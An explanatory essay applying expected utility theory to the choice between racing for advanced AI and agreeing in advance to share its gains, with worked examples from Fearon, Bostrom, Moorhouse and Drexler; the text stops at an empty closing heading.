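# Diminishing or linear returns to resources: how the shape of utility affects the choice between racing for advanced AI and sharing it

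## The choice between a share and a race, and how utility is measured

Two rivals developing advanced AI, such as states or companies, can race for the gains or agree beforehand to divide them, whoever develops it first. If they race, one may end up controlling nearly everything while the other keeps very little. The better option for each rival depends on its odds of winning, what happens to losers, and how much it values getting more once it already has a lot. An actor has little reason to gamble for all of an enormous surplus if it would value a tenth of it nearly as much, but much more reason if it would value the whole ten times as much as a tenth.

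Political scientists have studied choices of this form for decades, with territory as the prize and war as the gamble. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) describes two players who can keep $100 if they agree on how to split it, or fight over it. Fighting costs each player $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the full $100, so it is worth $30 on average to each ($50 less the $20). Players who care only about averages should therefore both prefer any split that leaves each with more than $30. An AI race has the same structure, though the prize is far larger and nobody knows the odds.

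### What the winner might win

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology or other powers large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. According to EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, a technology that would have allowed world domination in the year 1000 might not be enough today, and dominating the world may require much more than threatening to destroy it. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016) describe scenarios in which the first developer of superintelligent AI gains such a lead and determines the whole future. They also warn that developers competing to be first may cut back on safety research and testing.

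In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, pimpale observes that much thinking about AI policy takes the possibility of such an advantage for granted, which is not obviously right. In *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace 2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, participants argued over whether the United States had a decisive strategic advantage when it alone possessed atomic bombs. Joshua Fox thought that it may have, because an attack on Soviet cities, followed by rapid production of more bombs, could have led to American domination of the world. Another participant replied that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and that losing a few more cities would not have crippled it. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, agreed that very fast progress in AI could produce a decisive lead, especially if it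 took the world by surprise, but otherwise saw little reason to think AI exceptional.

Another comment in that discussion was about a hypothetical gamble in which the United States had a 50 percent chance of global hegemony and a 50 percent chance of destruction. The commenter wrote that the United States probably would not have taken it, whereas an AI with no aversion to risk might have. Two actors with the same odds and the same prize can reasonably choose differently, and the standard way to describe the difference is with utility.

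### Expected utility

Suppose an actor must choose between 50 units of some resource for certain and a coin flip that gives 100 units or nothing. Both options give 50 units on average, so their averages don't determine which is better. Expected utility theory assigns each outcome a number for how good it is, then averages those numbers instead of the amounts. If u(r) is the utility of ending up with r units, the certain option has expected utility u(50) and the coin flip has expected utility ½u(100) + ½u(0). The actor should choose the option with the higher expected utility.

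The worth of a resource is not always proportional to its amount. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with Daniel Bernoulli's 1738 example of a lottery ticket that costs 9,000 ducats and has an even chance of paying 20,000 ducats or nothing. The ticket pays 10,000 ducats on average, so a rich man does well to buy it, but a pauper does not because the 9,000 ducats matter too much to him.

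Decision theorists now mostly use utility to measure preference rather than pleasure, and the distances between utilities matter as well as their order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows this with the choice of whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60 percent. Suppose staying dry with an umbrella has a utility of 5, getting wet 0, and staying dry without an umbrella 10. Taking the umbrella then has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it 4. If the three utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, their order is the same, but taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it 4.4, so leaving it becomes the better choice. The only changes that never affect which choice is better are multiplying every utility by the same positive number and adding the same number to all of them. The worst outcome can therefore be set at 0 and the best at 1, as Fearon does for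 losing and winning a war.

### Four shapes

How an actor feels about the coin flip depends on the shape of u(r).

With linear utility, each extra unit is worth the same as the last, so only the average of a gamble matters. The actor is risk-neutral, and is indifferent between the sure 50 and the coin flip. With concave utility, each extra unit is worth less than the one before, so the utility curve rises but bends downward. The actor is risk-averse and takes the sure 50. With convex utility, each extra unit is worth more than the one before, and the actor is risk-seeking and prefers the coin flip. Economists use a number called relative risk aversion to measure how quickly the worth of extra units falls.

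Bounded utility cannot exceed some ceiling, however large the resources. A want that resources can nearly fill, such as a comfortable life for everyone in a country, is "resource-satiable". Bounded utility overlaps with concave utility, but some concave functions have no ceiling. The square root of resources, for example, grows ever more slowly but without limit. A bounded curve must eventually become almost flat. This matters a lot when the prize is very large, because almost all of the prize may then lie on the flat part. Bostrom and colleagues expect that AI-driven growth could nearly max out many resource-satiable values with a small fraction of GDP.

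A gamble's certainty equivalent is the sure amount that an actor finds exactly as good as the gamble. If u(r) is the square root of r, the coin flip between 100 units and nothing has an expected utility of ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5. A sure 25 units also has a utility of 5, so the certainty equivalent is 25. This actor would give up as much as half of the gamble's average value to avoid the risk. For an actor with linear utility the certainty equivalent is 50, and for one with convex utility it is more than 50.

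*All About Concave and Convex Agents*, an introductory online essay, describes an extremely convex agent, whose utility doubles with every additional unit of resources. With 100 units, it would stake them all on a one-in-a-thousand chance of ending up with 110, because ten more units multiply its utility by 1,024. One reader commented that such agents should nearly always ruin themselves before anyone has to bargain with them. Milder convexity does not have this consequence.

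A utility curve can change shape as resources grow. The essay's guess is that people's utility is convex at first, then concave, and finally linear at the extremes, once they have what they want for themselves and are motivated mainly by altruism. A person's caution about a salary or a mortgage is therefore weak evidence about their attitude to a prize thousands of times larger.

Some philosophers doubt that the utility curve captures caution at all. Someone could value every unit of resources equally and still dislike risk. The orthodox theory explains attitudes to risk by desires about concrete outcomes, and Stefansson and Bradley (2019), in *What is risk aversion?*, report the criticism that it conflates two types of attitude. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes expected utility as the prevailing theory of rational choice but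 lists risk aversion as one of four major challenges to it. If the critics are right, an actor could be more reluctant to race than its utility over resources implies.

### The break-even chance of winning

The same reasoning gives a formula for the choice between a share and a race. Let R be the whole prize and s the fraction that the agreement guarantees, so that the share is worth u(sR). Let L, the loser's floor, be what the losing side keeps after the race. An actor that wins with probability p then values the race at

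p × u(R) + (1 − p) × u(L).

The share is better when u(sR) is greater than this. Subtracting u(L) from both sides and dividing by u(R) − u(L), which is positive as long as winning beats losing, gives the condition p < p*, where

p* = [u(sR) − u(L)] / [u(R) − u(L)].

This p* is the break-even win probability. The actor prefers the share if its chance of winning the race is below p*, and the race if it is above. In utility terms, p* is how much better the share is than losing, as a fraction of how much better winning is than losing. If losing has utility 0 and winning has utility 1, p* is the utility of the share.

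Here are the results for a prize of 100 units and an offer of half. In the last column, the loser gets 20 units instead of nothing.

| Shape | Example of u(r) | Certainty equivalent of a coin flip for 100 or 0 | p* if the loser keeps 0 | p* if the loser keeps 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convex | r² | 71 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Linear | r | 50 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Concave | √r | 25 | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| Concave and bounded | r / (r + 10) | 8 | 0.92 | 0.69 |

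An actor with the bounded curve would turn down a half share only if its chance of winning were above 92 percent. The convex actor would race at anything over 25 percent, so two such actors with even odds would both reject an even split. A better outcome for the loser lowers the threshold in every row, and lowers it most for the two concave actors, because much of their reluctance to race came from the fear of ending up with nothing.

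The political scientist Barry O'Neill uses almost the same quantity in *Risk Aversion in International Relations Theory* (1998). He calls it the "critical probability", the minimum chance of winning that a person would require before choosing the gamble, and notes that a more risk-averse person has a higher one. Psychologists have asked people for such numbers directly. In one such question, Karen can become a doctor, with money assured, or go to music school and try for the career she really wants. Respondents say how likely success in music must be before she should take the chance.

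The formula is deliberately simple. It assumes that the actor receives its share, that somebody wins the race, and that racing itself costs nothing. In Fearon's example, fighting for a $100 prize costs $20. For a player with linear utility who is offered half the prize, this cost raises p* from 0.5 to 0.7, because a 70 percent chance of $100, minus $20, is worth $50.

### Resources, outcomes and the numbers in a game matrix

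Arguments about racing often slide between three different things that go by the name of utility or payoff.

Utility over resources, the u(r) used so far, measures how good an outcome the actor could reach with a given amount of something countable. Only this kind of utility can be called concave or convex, since "each extra unit" means nothing without a unit. The choice of unit can also change the shape of the curve. O'Neill imagines an investor who puts $10,000 away for ten years at an uncertain rate of interest, and whose utility is the rate raised to the power of 1.5. That curve is convex, so the investor is risk-seeking about interest rates. But if the same utilities are plotted against the money at the end of the ten years, the curve is concave, at least for rates above about 6 percent, even though the investor and the decision haven't changed. An actor in the AI case might likewise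 be risk-averse about income but not about computing power or territory, so anyone who claims that a state has "diminishing returns" needs to say which resource they mean.

Utility over outcomes covers everything the actor cares about in how things turn out, including what can't be counted. Losing an AI race might mean a smaller economy, or it might mean occupation, which doesn't obviously correspond to any number of resource units. O'Neill thinks most decisions in international politics involve outcomes that are similarly hard to quantify. An earlier model of war placed defeat, the status quo and victory at equal distances along a line and inferred the leader's attitude to risk from the resulting curve. O'Neill objects that the distances are arbitrary. If defeat is divided into "losing badly", "losing" and "losing indecisively", the model can reclassify a risk-averse leader as risk-seeking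 even though no preference has changed. This objection doesn't apply to the break-even probability, which uses only the utilities of winning, losing and sharing and so stays the same however those outcomes are spaced along a line. If losing means occupation, u(L) is the utility of occupation and the formula still works.

The numbers in a game matrix, a grid listing what each player gets from each combination of choices, are utilities, so they already reflect any caution about risk. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* gives a matrix for two sides that can each wage limited or total war. Each side gets 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if neither does. If only one holds back, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. With these numbers, a side should hold back if it thinks the other is at least 50 percent likely to do the same. A reader who mistook the numbers for shares of territory and took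 their square roots to allow for caution would count that caution twice and raise the required confidence to about 79 percent.

In an exam question, O'Neill asks students whether a risk-averse person would choose a sure outcome with a utility of 100 or a gamble with an expected utility of 100. The person is indifferent, because the utilities already include the aversion to risk, but students tend to answer that the person will choose the sure outcome.

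A reader therefore can't tell from a matrix alone whether its author assumed linear, concave or convex returns. A payoff of 0.4 might stand for two-fifths of the world's resources or for a hundredth of them. Goldstein's paper also has a bargaining model in which the shape is visible. A side with a 50 percent chance of winning a war that destroys 20 percent of the resources values the war at 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. This is the average quantity of resources the side would get, so using it as the value of fighting means assuming linear utility.

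### Whose utility it is

A state has a government, whose members disagree and lose elections, and a population that bears most of the consequences. Writing u(r) for a state treats them all as a single mind that ranks every outcome and acts on the ranking. Fearon acknowledges this assumption and suggests that "rational unitary-actor explanations" would be a more accurate label for the article's subject. Fearon considers leaders who enjoy the benefits of a war while others bear the burden very important in practice, but leaves them out of the article. Goldstein also leaves them out, on the grounds that one can do little to predict the motives of particular leaders or interest groups in the future.

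Pretending that a government has a single set of preferences is useful because it replaces a vague question about national character with a question about what chance of winning the government would require before it turned down a given share. Companies raise the same difficulty on a smaller scale, since a company's founder, directors and shareholders might each give a different answer.

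## The argument that a guaranteed share beats the gamble

The case for dividing the gains from advanced AI has four premises:

1. The surplus is enormous. The winner of a race would control vastly more than either side has now, while the loser would keep very little.
2. Both sides have concave utility over the relevant range, so the second half of the surplus is worth much less to them than the first.
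3. Neither side is sure to win.
4. An agreement can guarantee each side's share.

Therefore, both sides prefer some division of the surplus to a race for all of it.

The guaranteed shares can be unequal. A side that is very likely to win can reasonably ask for most of the surplus, and its rival may do well to accept the small remainder. Concave utility makes the deal possible, because two risk-averse rivals both gain by exchanging a gamble for its average. How much they gain depends on how much the outcomes of winning and losing differ.

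### Early versions of the argument

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) contains an early version of this argument. If the observable universe is as uninhabited as it looks, it has more than one vacant galaxy for each person alive. Bostrom thinks most people would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion galaxies. Someone whose utility was linear in galaxies would be indifferent. Bostrom concludes that self-interest should generally favour deals that guarantee everyone a share, even a tiny one.

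Bostrom also gives reasons why the second premise might fail. Someone who wants to create as many happy lives as possible has linear utility, because a billion galaxies could support a billion times more of those lives than one galaxy could. No amount of wealth can satisfy everyone who wants to be the richest. Future technology might also give the very rich more to buy. If minds ran on computers, a billionaire could pay for a thousand times more computing power than a millionaire and so perhaps a thousand times more subjective life, which money can't buy today.

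Bostrom doubts that this last possibility would make a selfish person's utility fully linear. Physics limits how far extra resources can lengthen a life that has to be lived one moment after another. People may also be risk-averse about years of life. He expects most would choose a guaranteed 2,000 extra years over a one-in-ten chance of 30,000, even though the gamble averages 3,000.

Bostrom and colleagues later applied the argument to public policy. Nobody is sure when or where advanced AI will arrive, or who will build it. They compare this uncertainty to the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which people choose the rules of society without knowing their own place in it. They assume that most actors have rapidly diminishing marginal utility in wealth, and that the same is plausibly true of power for typical individuals. Most actors would then benefit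 from an insurance-like scheme that redistributes some of the gains from superintelligence, in which each gives up part of its winnings if it wins and receives a payment if it loses. The paper gives no measurements of how quickly utility diminishes, so it supports the second premise mainly by appeal to plausibility.

Bostrom and colleagues also argue that a good outcome for everyone could become cheap. They imagine an economy so large that 5 percent of world GDP would pay every person $40,000 a year. By their calculation, this would require a GDP of about $6 quadrillion, 50 to 75 times the 2017 level, or roughly six doublings. World GDP per person doubled about every 35 years over the past century, but the economist Robin Hanson has estimated that the economy could double every year or even every month after human-level machine intelligence arrives. The technologist Eric Drexler has also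 based an argument for cooperation on the expansion of resources.

If a state became so rich that 0.1 percent of its GDP could give everyone in the world an excellent life, it would matter enormously whether it gave 0.1 percent or nothing, and much less whether it gave 0.1 percent or 10 percent. Bostrom and colleagues call this minimal generosity "epsilon-magnanimity", after the usual mathematical symbol for a very small quantity. The idea applies to any want that a limited amount of resources can satisfy, if nobody strongly opposes it except because of its cost. In one of their examples, a planner who cares mostly about consumers and only slightly about farm animals might allow factory farming while the country is poor, but would discourage it once the country became rich enough.

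Insurance gives actors a reason to share because they might lose, so they have to arrange it before they know who has won. Epsilon-magnanimity depends on the winner caring at least slightly about other people, and a winner could still share for that reason after the race.

Sharing might also make the race less dangerous. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that rivals have less reason to fight over who builds the first superintelligence if everyone will benefit equally from it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result with a mathematical model of a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at essentially all cognitive tasks. In the model, two rivals each have a reason to deploy early if whoever finishes second gets almost nothing. Splitting the prize equally removes that reason, so each can wait until the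 expected benefits of deployment outweigh the risk that the AI is misaligned.

### Forethought's worked example

Fin Moorhouse's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?*, published by the research organisation Forethought in March 2026, quantifies the argument. It begins with a small case of ordinary risk-sharing. Two agents each have an even chance of ending up with 100 units or 25, and whenever one gets 100 the other gets 25. Both have square-root utility, so the gamble has an expected utility of ½ × 10 + ½ × 5 = 7.5. If they agree to pool everything and split it equally, each gets 62.5 units for certain, with a utility of about 7.91. The gain is modest because the gamble was already as good for each agent as a certain 56 units.

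The great-power example has the same structure but much larger differences. The United States and China each control 10 units of resources today. Without a deal, one gains a decisive strategic advantage and ends up with 10,000 units, while the other falls to 1. With a deal, they divide the 10,000. Each side's utility is the base-10 logarithm of its resources, so going from 1 unit to 10 is worth as much to it as going from 1,000 to 10,000.

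Losing therefore has a utility of 0 and winning a utility of 4. At even odds the race has an expected utility of 2, the same as receiving 100 units for certain, so 100 units is its certainty equivalent. An even split would give each side 5,000 units, fifty times as much.

An even split has a utility of log₁₀(5,000), or about 3.70. Winning has a utility of 4 and losing has a utility of 0, so racing has a higher expected utility than the split only if a country's chance of winning exceeds 3.70 ÷ 4, or about 92 percent. This is true for both countries, so both prefer an even split whenever the American chance of winning is between about 8 and 92 percent.

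The 10 units that each side holds today do not affect these results, because Moorhouse assumes that the two sides will race if they make no deal. Those units would matter if both sides could stay as they are. Ten units have a utility of 1, so a side would prefer the race to the present whenever its chance of winning was above 25 percent.

Moorhouse measures the gains from a deal by the surplus left after each side receives its certainty equivalent. If p is the American chance of winning, the certainty equivalents are 10^(4p) units for the United States and 10^(4(1 − p)) for China. At even odds they add up to 200 units, which leaves 9,800 to bargain over. The table shows how the surplus changes as one side becomes more likely to win. The surpluses are Moorhouse's, except the one for 80 percent, which follows from the same formula.

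| Leader's chance of winning | Least the leader would accept | Least the other side would accept | Surplus | Surplus as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 | 98% |
| 80% | 1,585 | 6.3 | 8,409 | 84% |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 | 60% |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,689 | 37% |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 | 9% |

A fairly strong favourite still has a lot to gain from a deal. With an 80 percent chance of winning, the leader would accept anything over 16 percent of the total. At 99 percent, it would insist on at least 91 percent, and the other side would settle for almost nothing. Moorhouse writes that some acceptable deal exists at any odds short of certainty. With these exact numbers, the limit is about 99.999 percent, an unimportant difference that arises because the race leaves the two sides with 10,001 units in total, while the agreement divides only 10,000.

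The example also shows why small guarantees matter. If the two sides agree that the loser will receive 1 percent of the total, the winner gets 9,900 units and the loser gets 100. By the same method, this gamble at even odds is as good as 995 units for certain, almost ten times the value of the unrestricted race. With a 10 percent guarantee, it is as good as 3,000 units. Bostrom suggested a similar rule in *Superintelligence*: states could agree that if one of them exceeded, say, 90 percent of world GDP, it would distribute the excess evenly to everyone. His version for companies is a "windfall clause", under which a firm shares out any profits above a very high ceiling, such as a trillion dollars a year.

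These results depend on the assumption of logarithmic utility, which Moorhouse chooses for illustration without offering evidence that governments value resources this way. They also depend on how much the loser keeps. If the loser kept 10 units instead of 1, the certainty equivalent at even odds would rise from 100 units to 316.

### Why early deals are worth more

Bostrom argued in 2014 that collaboration should start as early as possible, because a project that knows it is winning has little selfish reason to share. Moorhouse derives a more general result, which holds even if one side is ahead.

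It rests on two facts. First, rational actors who share the same information can't expect the odds to move in a particular direction. If they expected the American chance of winning to rise from 60 to 70 percent by next year, they should already put it at 70. Their average forecast of tomorrow's probability therefore equals today's probability, which makes the probability a martingale. Second, the surplus, 10,000 − 10^(4p) − 10^(4(1 − p)), is a concave function of p, so a move in the odds towards certainty reduces the surplus by more than an equal move the other way could increase it.

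By Jensen's inequality, the average value of a concave function over several possible inputs is never higher than its value at the average input. This is also why a risk-averse actor prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same average payoff. Here it means that the expected surplus can shrink but not grow as news about the race arrives.

For instance, suppose the United States has an 80 percent chance of winning, and next year's news will change this to 95 or 65 percent with equal probability. The surplus today is 8,409 units. A change to 65 percent would add about 1,170 units, but a change to 95 percent would remove 4,720, so the expected surplus next year is about 6,630.

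The side that is ahead may still want to wait. Suppose that any deal, now or later, gives each side its certainty equivalent plus half of the surplus. In the case just described, a deal today would give the United States 5,789 units and China 4,211. If they wait, the United States will get either 8,154 or 5,186 units. With logarithmic utility, that is as good as getting 6,503 for certain, so the United States does better by waiting. China would get either 1,846 or 4,814 units, which is as good as only 2,981 for certain, so it would rather make a deal now.

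Moorhouse answers that the weaker side can offer the stronger one a larger share now in exchange for not waiting. In this case, waiting is worth 6,503 units to the United States and 2,981 to China, or 9,484 in total, but they have 10,000 to divide today. China could offer the United States 6,700 units now and keep 3,300, and both would be better off than if they waited. Moorhouse appeals to the Coase theorem, which holds that parties who can bargain freely and without transaction costs will find such improvements. Real negotiations are slow and politically difficult, so a frontrunner could hold out even when a better deal was available.

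Agreeing early also has drawbacks. Moorhouse worries most that people will make enormous and irreversible decisions before they understand them. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth, and most people, living through hyperinflation and unfamiliar with shares, sold them almost immediately for very little. An agreement with an expiry date would limit the damage from a mistake. The 1959 Antarctic Treaty, for example, provided for a review after 30 years. But if one power were much stronger by the time of the review, it could demand better terms, and the original deal would lose much of its value as insurance.

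Others have questioned whether the terms need settling so soon. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of Moorhouse's summary, *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026), Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested agreeing only on general principles of exchange and trusting wiser actors in the future to interpret them fairly. A LessWrong reader of the summary went further, arguing that some kinds of agents could compensate the losers afterwards as though they had made a deal beforehand, much as if an insurance company paid everyone whose house had burned down and then collected the premiums. The reader conceded that not all agents might be capable of this by the time it first mattered. This approach would also require the winner to give up resources that nobody could make it surrender, so it's a weak substitute for a deal between rivals who distrust each other.

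Two more participants in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion proposed different deals. OscarD worried that two separate powers expanding into space could still threaten or fight each other, and suggested that the United States and China build a joint superintelligence in which both have influence. Michael Dickens preferred an agreement not to build superintelligence until there is broad consensus on how to make it safe. In Moorhouse's example, staying at 10 units each is worse for both sides than racing at even odds, so the argument for waiting depends on the risk of catastrophe, which the example leaves out.

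### Objections to each premise

Some critics doubt the first premise, that the winner would take nearly everything. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) questions whether the first country to develop AGI could completely dominate its rivals. If it could not, the paper points out, losing is much less frightening, since the losers might catch up and the winner could not dominate all of them together. Miles Brundage, commenting on *Superintelligence 28*, part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, says that many of Bostrom's proposals depend on AI becoming easy to improve, and that some make less sense if progress is "a long and incremental slog".

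This objection weakens the case for insurance but isn't a case for racing. If the winner ended up with 9,000 units and the loser with 1,000, a side with logarithmic utility would still prefer an even split unless its chance of winning was above about 73 percent, compared with 92 percent in the original example. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum themselves conclude that racing is in nobody's interest, partly because the prize is smaller than supporters of racing think.

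Objections to the second premise concern what the actors want. An actor with linear utility gains nothing from exchanging a gamble for its average payoff, and the same may be true of an actor that cares about its position relative to its rival. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a state's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. If the two states divide a fixed total of capability, a state with these preferences is indifferent between half for certain and an even chance of all or nothing, so the surplus that Moorhouse calculates would disappear.

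The third premise may not hold for a frontrunner who is confident of winning. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) acknowledges that an actor who expects to win might rationally prefer racing, but replies that the winner is uncertain and that even current leaders should expect to lose from an uncoordinated race. That reply depends on the risk of disaster as well as on uncertainty about the winner. *Tom Davidson's Shortform* predicts that American companies will probably develop superintelligence, but also calls it "genuinely unclear" which country will get there first. These statements are compatible, and in Moorhouse's example even a probable winner should want a deal, so a lead mostly changes the terms.

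Disagreement about the odds could threaten a deal more than one side's lead would. Moorhouse assumes that both sides estimate the odds in the same way, but each might overrate its own chances. In the example, if both believed they had a 90 percent chance of winning, each would demand at least 3,981 units, and there would still be enough for both. If both put their chances at 93 percent, each would demand about 5,250, and no division could satisfy them. Two very overconfident sides could therefore still agree under logarithmic utility, while even slight overconfidence on both sides would prevent agreement under linear utility.

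A problem for the fourth premise is that the winner could refuse to hand over the promised share. Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, notes that other countries cannot, by definition, meaningfully constrain a state with a decisive strategic advantage, even if it reneges on earlier treaties. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, make a similar point about promises to share AI models, since either country could secretly keep a better one for itself. They propose joint development instead. Moorhouse is unsure whether anyone could enforce a resource-sharing deal but is "more hopeful than not". The first and fourth premises are hard to satisfy together, because the more the winner would dominate, the more valuable a guarantee is to the loser and the harder it is for the loser to enforce.

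## How much diminishing return the argument needs, and what has been measured

The case for sharing depends on both rivals having concave utility, and its strength depends on how concave that utility is. An actor that values the second half of the surplus slightly less than the first will still race if its odds of winning are fairly good, while one that barely values the second half will hardly ever race. Moorhouse's great-power example uses logarithmic utility, but more or less concave utility would make the argument much stronger or weaker. Economists have spent decades trying to measure how concave people's utility actually is.

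### A family of utility curves

Economists write relative risk aversion as γ (gamma). If an actor's resources grow by 1 percent, the worth of one more unit falls by about γ percent. The usual simplification is to suppose that γ is the same at every level of resources. Layard, Mayraz and Nickell (2007), in *The Marginal Utility of Income*, do this in a study of happiness, using a formula that in the present notation is

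u(r) = (r^(1 − γ) − 1) / (1 − γ)

for any γ other than 1, and u(r) = log r when γ is exactly 1.

With γ = 0 the formula gives a straight line, and with γ = 0.5 it gives a rescaled square root. Utility rises without limit for any γ up to and including 1, but has a ceiling for any γ above 1. At γ = 2, the formula simplifies to 1 − 1/r, so ten units of resources have a utility of 0.9, a hundred units have 0.99, and utility never reaches 1.

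With γ = 1, as Layard and colleagues point out, an extra dollar is worth ten times as much to someone earning $10,000 as to someone earning $100,000. With γ = 0.5 it is worth about three times as much, and with γ = 2 a hundred times as much.

The table below applies the formula to two rivals who can split a prize evenly or race for it, where the loser of the race keeps 1 unit. The second column gives the certainty equivalent of a race for 10,000 units at even odds. The remaining columns give p*, the chance of winning above which an actor would race rather than accept half.

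| γ | Certainty equivalent (prize of 10,000) | p*, prize of 100 | p*, prize of 10,000 | p*, prize of 1 million | p* as the prize grows without limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (linear) | 5,000 | 49.5% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 0.5 (square root) | 2,550 | 67.5% | 70.4% | 70.7% | 70.7% |
| 0.9 | 279 | 81.9% | 88.9% | 91.1% | 93.3% |
| 1 (logarithm) | 100 | 84.9% | 92.5% | 95.0% | 100% |
| 1.25 | 11 | 91.2% | 97.9% | 99.4% | 100% |
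| 2 | 2 | 99.0% | 99.99% | 99.9999% | 100% |

With a prize of 10,000 units, an actor with γ = 2 would accept half even if it were 99.9 percent sure of winning.

How overconfident two actors can be and still reach a deal also depends on γ. Two square-root actors who each think they have a 75 percent chance of winning can't reach an agreement, but two logarithmic actors with the same beliefs easily can.

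The differences in p* between the utility curves are larger when the share is small. If a weaker side can get only a tenth of the 10,000 units, p* is 10 percent for a linear actor, 31 percent for a square-root actor, 75 percent for a logarithmic actor and 99.9 percent for an actor with γ = 2.

### When a bigger prize helps

For a mildly concave actor, a larger prize soon stops strengthening the case for sharing, even though people who argue for sharing often stress how enormous the surplus could be. If the prize R grows while the loser's floor stays fixed, the floor becomes negligible, and for any γ below 1 the threshold p* approaches s^(1 − γ), where s is the share on offer. With half on offer and γ = 0.5, that limit is the square root of 0.5, or 70.7 percent, and no prize can raise the threshold above that. The threshold approaches 100 percent only if γ is 1 or more.

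An actor that accepts half of a 10,000-unit prize gives up the last doubling, from 5,000 units to 10,000. An actor with logarithmic utility values every doubling equally, and there are about 13.3 doublings between 1 and 10,000, so the last one is worth about 7.5 percent of the total gain in utility. Half the prize therefore provides about 92.5 percent of that gain. A bigger prize contains more doublings, so the last one is a smaller share of the total.

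For an actor with square-root utility, each doubling of resources is worth 41 percent more than the one before. Once the prize is large, the last doubling therefore makes up about 29 percent of the total value, no matter how many doublings precede it. When γ is above 1, each doubling is worth less than the one before, and the last soon adds almost nothing to the total.

Even the logarithmic actor's threshold approaches certainty very slowly as the prize grows relative to the loser's floor. It reaches 99 percent only when the prize is 2^100, or about 10^30, times the floor.

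All this assumes that the loser's floor stays fixed while the prize grows, which it may not. If the loser always kept 1 percent of the prize, the size of the prize would not affect the choice of any actor with a constant γ, because that choice depends only on the ratios between outcomes. A logarithmic actor's threshold, for example, would always be 85 percent. So the case for sharing grows without limit as the surplus grows only if the loser gets almost none of the surplus and utility is at least as concave as a logarithm.

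### Drexler's expansion argument

Eric Drexler's argument for cooperation, in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, starts with two actors who divide a fixed quantity of resources, so whatever one gains the other loses. If the total grows by half, both can gain, but each still has a strong incentive to take 90 percent instead of 50. If it grows a thousandfold, Drexler argues, the difference between 50 and 90 percent looks fairly small from where the actors stand today, and getting a substantial share matters more than getting the largest one. "Paretotopian" comes from the economic term "Pareto improvement", a change that leaves at least one party better off and nobody worse off.

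Growth widens the range of splits that leave both actors better off than they are now. Suppose each starts with half. If the total grows by half, both gain as long as each gets more than a third of the new total. If it grows a thousandfold, each needs only 0.05 percent of the new total to keep what it has. An actor left with 10 percent would lose 70 percent of its current holdings in the first case but have 200 times as much as it has now in the second.

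The incentive to take more remains, however. Drexler uses logarithmic utility, under which moving from 50 to 90 percent of the total is worth log(0.9 / 0.5), or about 0.59 in natural logarithms. The size of the total cancels out, so the gain is the same after either expansion and would be the same with no expansion at all.

As the total grows, the extra value of taking 90 percent shrinks relative to the gain from a fair half. Receiving half of the expanded total is worth 0.41 more than today's position if the total grows by 50 percent, and 6.91 more if it grows a thousandfold. The extra value of taking 90 percent is therefore 1.45 times the gain from a fair half in the first case, but only 0.085 times that gain in the second.

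The comparison matters if trying for a larger share is risky. Suppose an actor can either accept a fair half or try for 90 percent, and a failed attempt leaves it with what it has today. With logarithmic utility, it should try if its chance of success is above 41 percent when total resources grow by half, but the chance must be above 92 percent when they grow a thousandfold. If trying takes no resources and carries no risk, it should try in both cases. Drexler's argument therefore also needs the claim that grabbing for more invites opposition and conflict, which could lose the actor far more than it would gain.

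The argument also needs utility to be concave enough. The next table shows the same ratio for other values of γ. The ratio is the extra value of having 90 percent rather than 50 percent, divided by the gain from a fair half.

| γ | Total grows by half | Total grows a thousandfold | Growth without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 1.45 | 0.085 | 0 |
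| 2 | 0.89 | 0.0004 | 0 |

If an actor's utility is the square root of its resources, the reward for greed never falls below about a third of the gain from a half share. Drexler's conclusion is much more convincing when γ is 1 or higher, because the ratio then keeps falling towards zero as resources grow. Drexler also notes that some desires can be satisfied, which makes utility more concave. Information and similar goods reduce conflict too, he adds, because one actor's use of them leaves just as much for everyone else.

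In a footnote, Drexler admits that the logarithm doesn't quite capture the intuition behind the argument. It implies that raising someone's yearly spending from $100,000 to $200,000 is worth as much as raising it from $100 million to $200 million. Most people on $100,000 would care far more about the first doubling. Drexler infers that the relative value of two outcomes depends on the position from which people compare them. The argument therefore concerns a single decision about a very large expansion, not a series of small decisions.

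A steeper curve would explain the same intuition without any change of viewpoint. At γ = 2, going from $100,000 to $200,000 is worth a thousand times as much as going from $100 million to $200 million. But the two explanations predict different behavior. An actor with a fixed, steep curve cares less and less about extra resources as it gets richer, whereas one that judges everything from its current position will be just as greedy after the expansion as before it. This second kind of actor might accept an even split now and then demand better terms at every later stage.

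Drexler puts ordinary global growth at about 3.5 percent a year. At that rate the world economy takes about 12 years to grow by half and 200 years to grow a thousandfold, so governments have little experience making decisions about thousandfold growth.

### A small linear component

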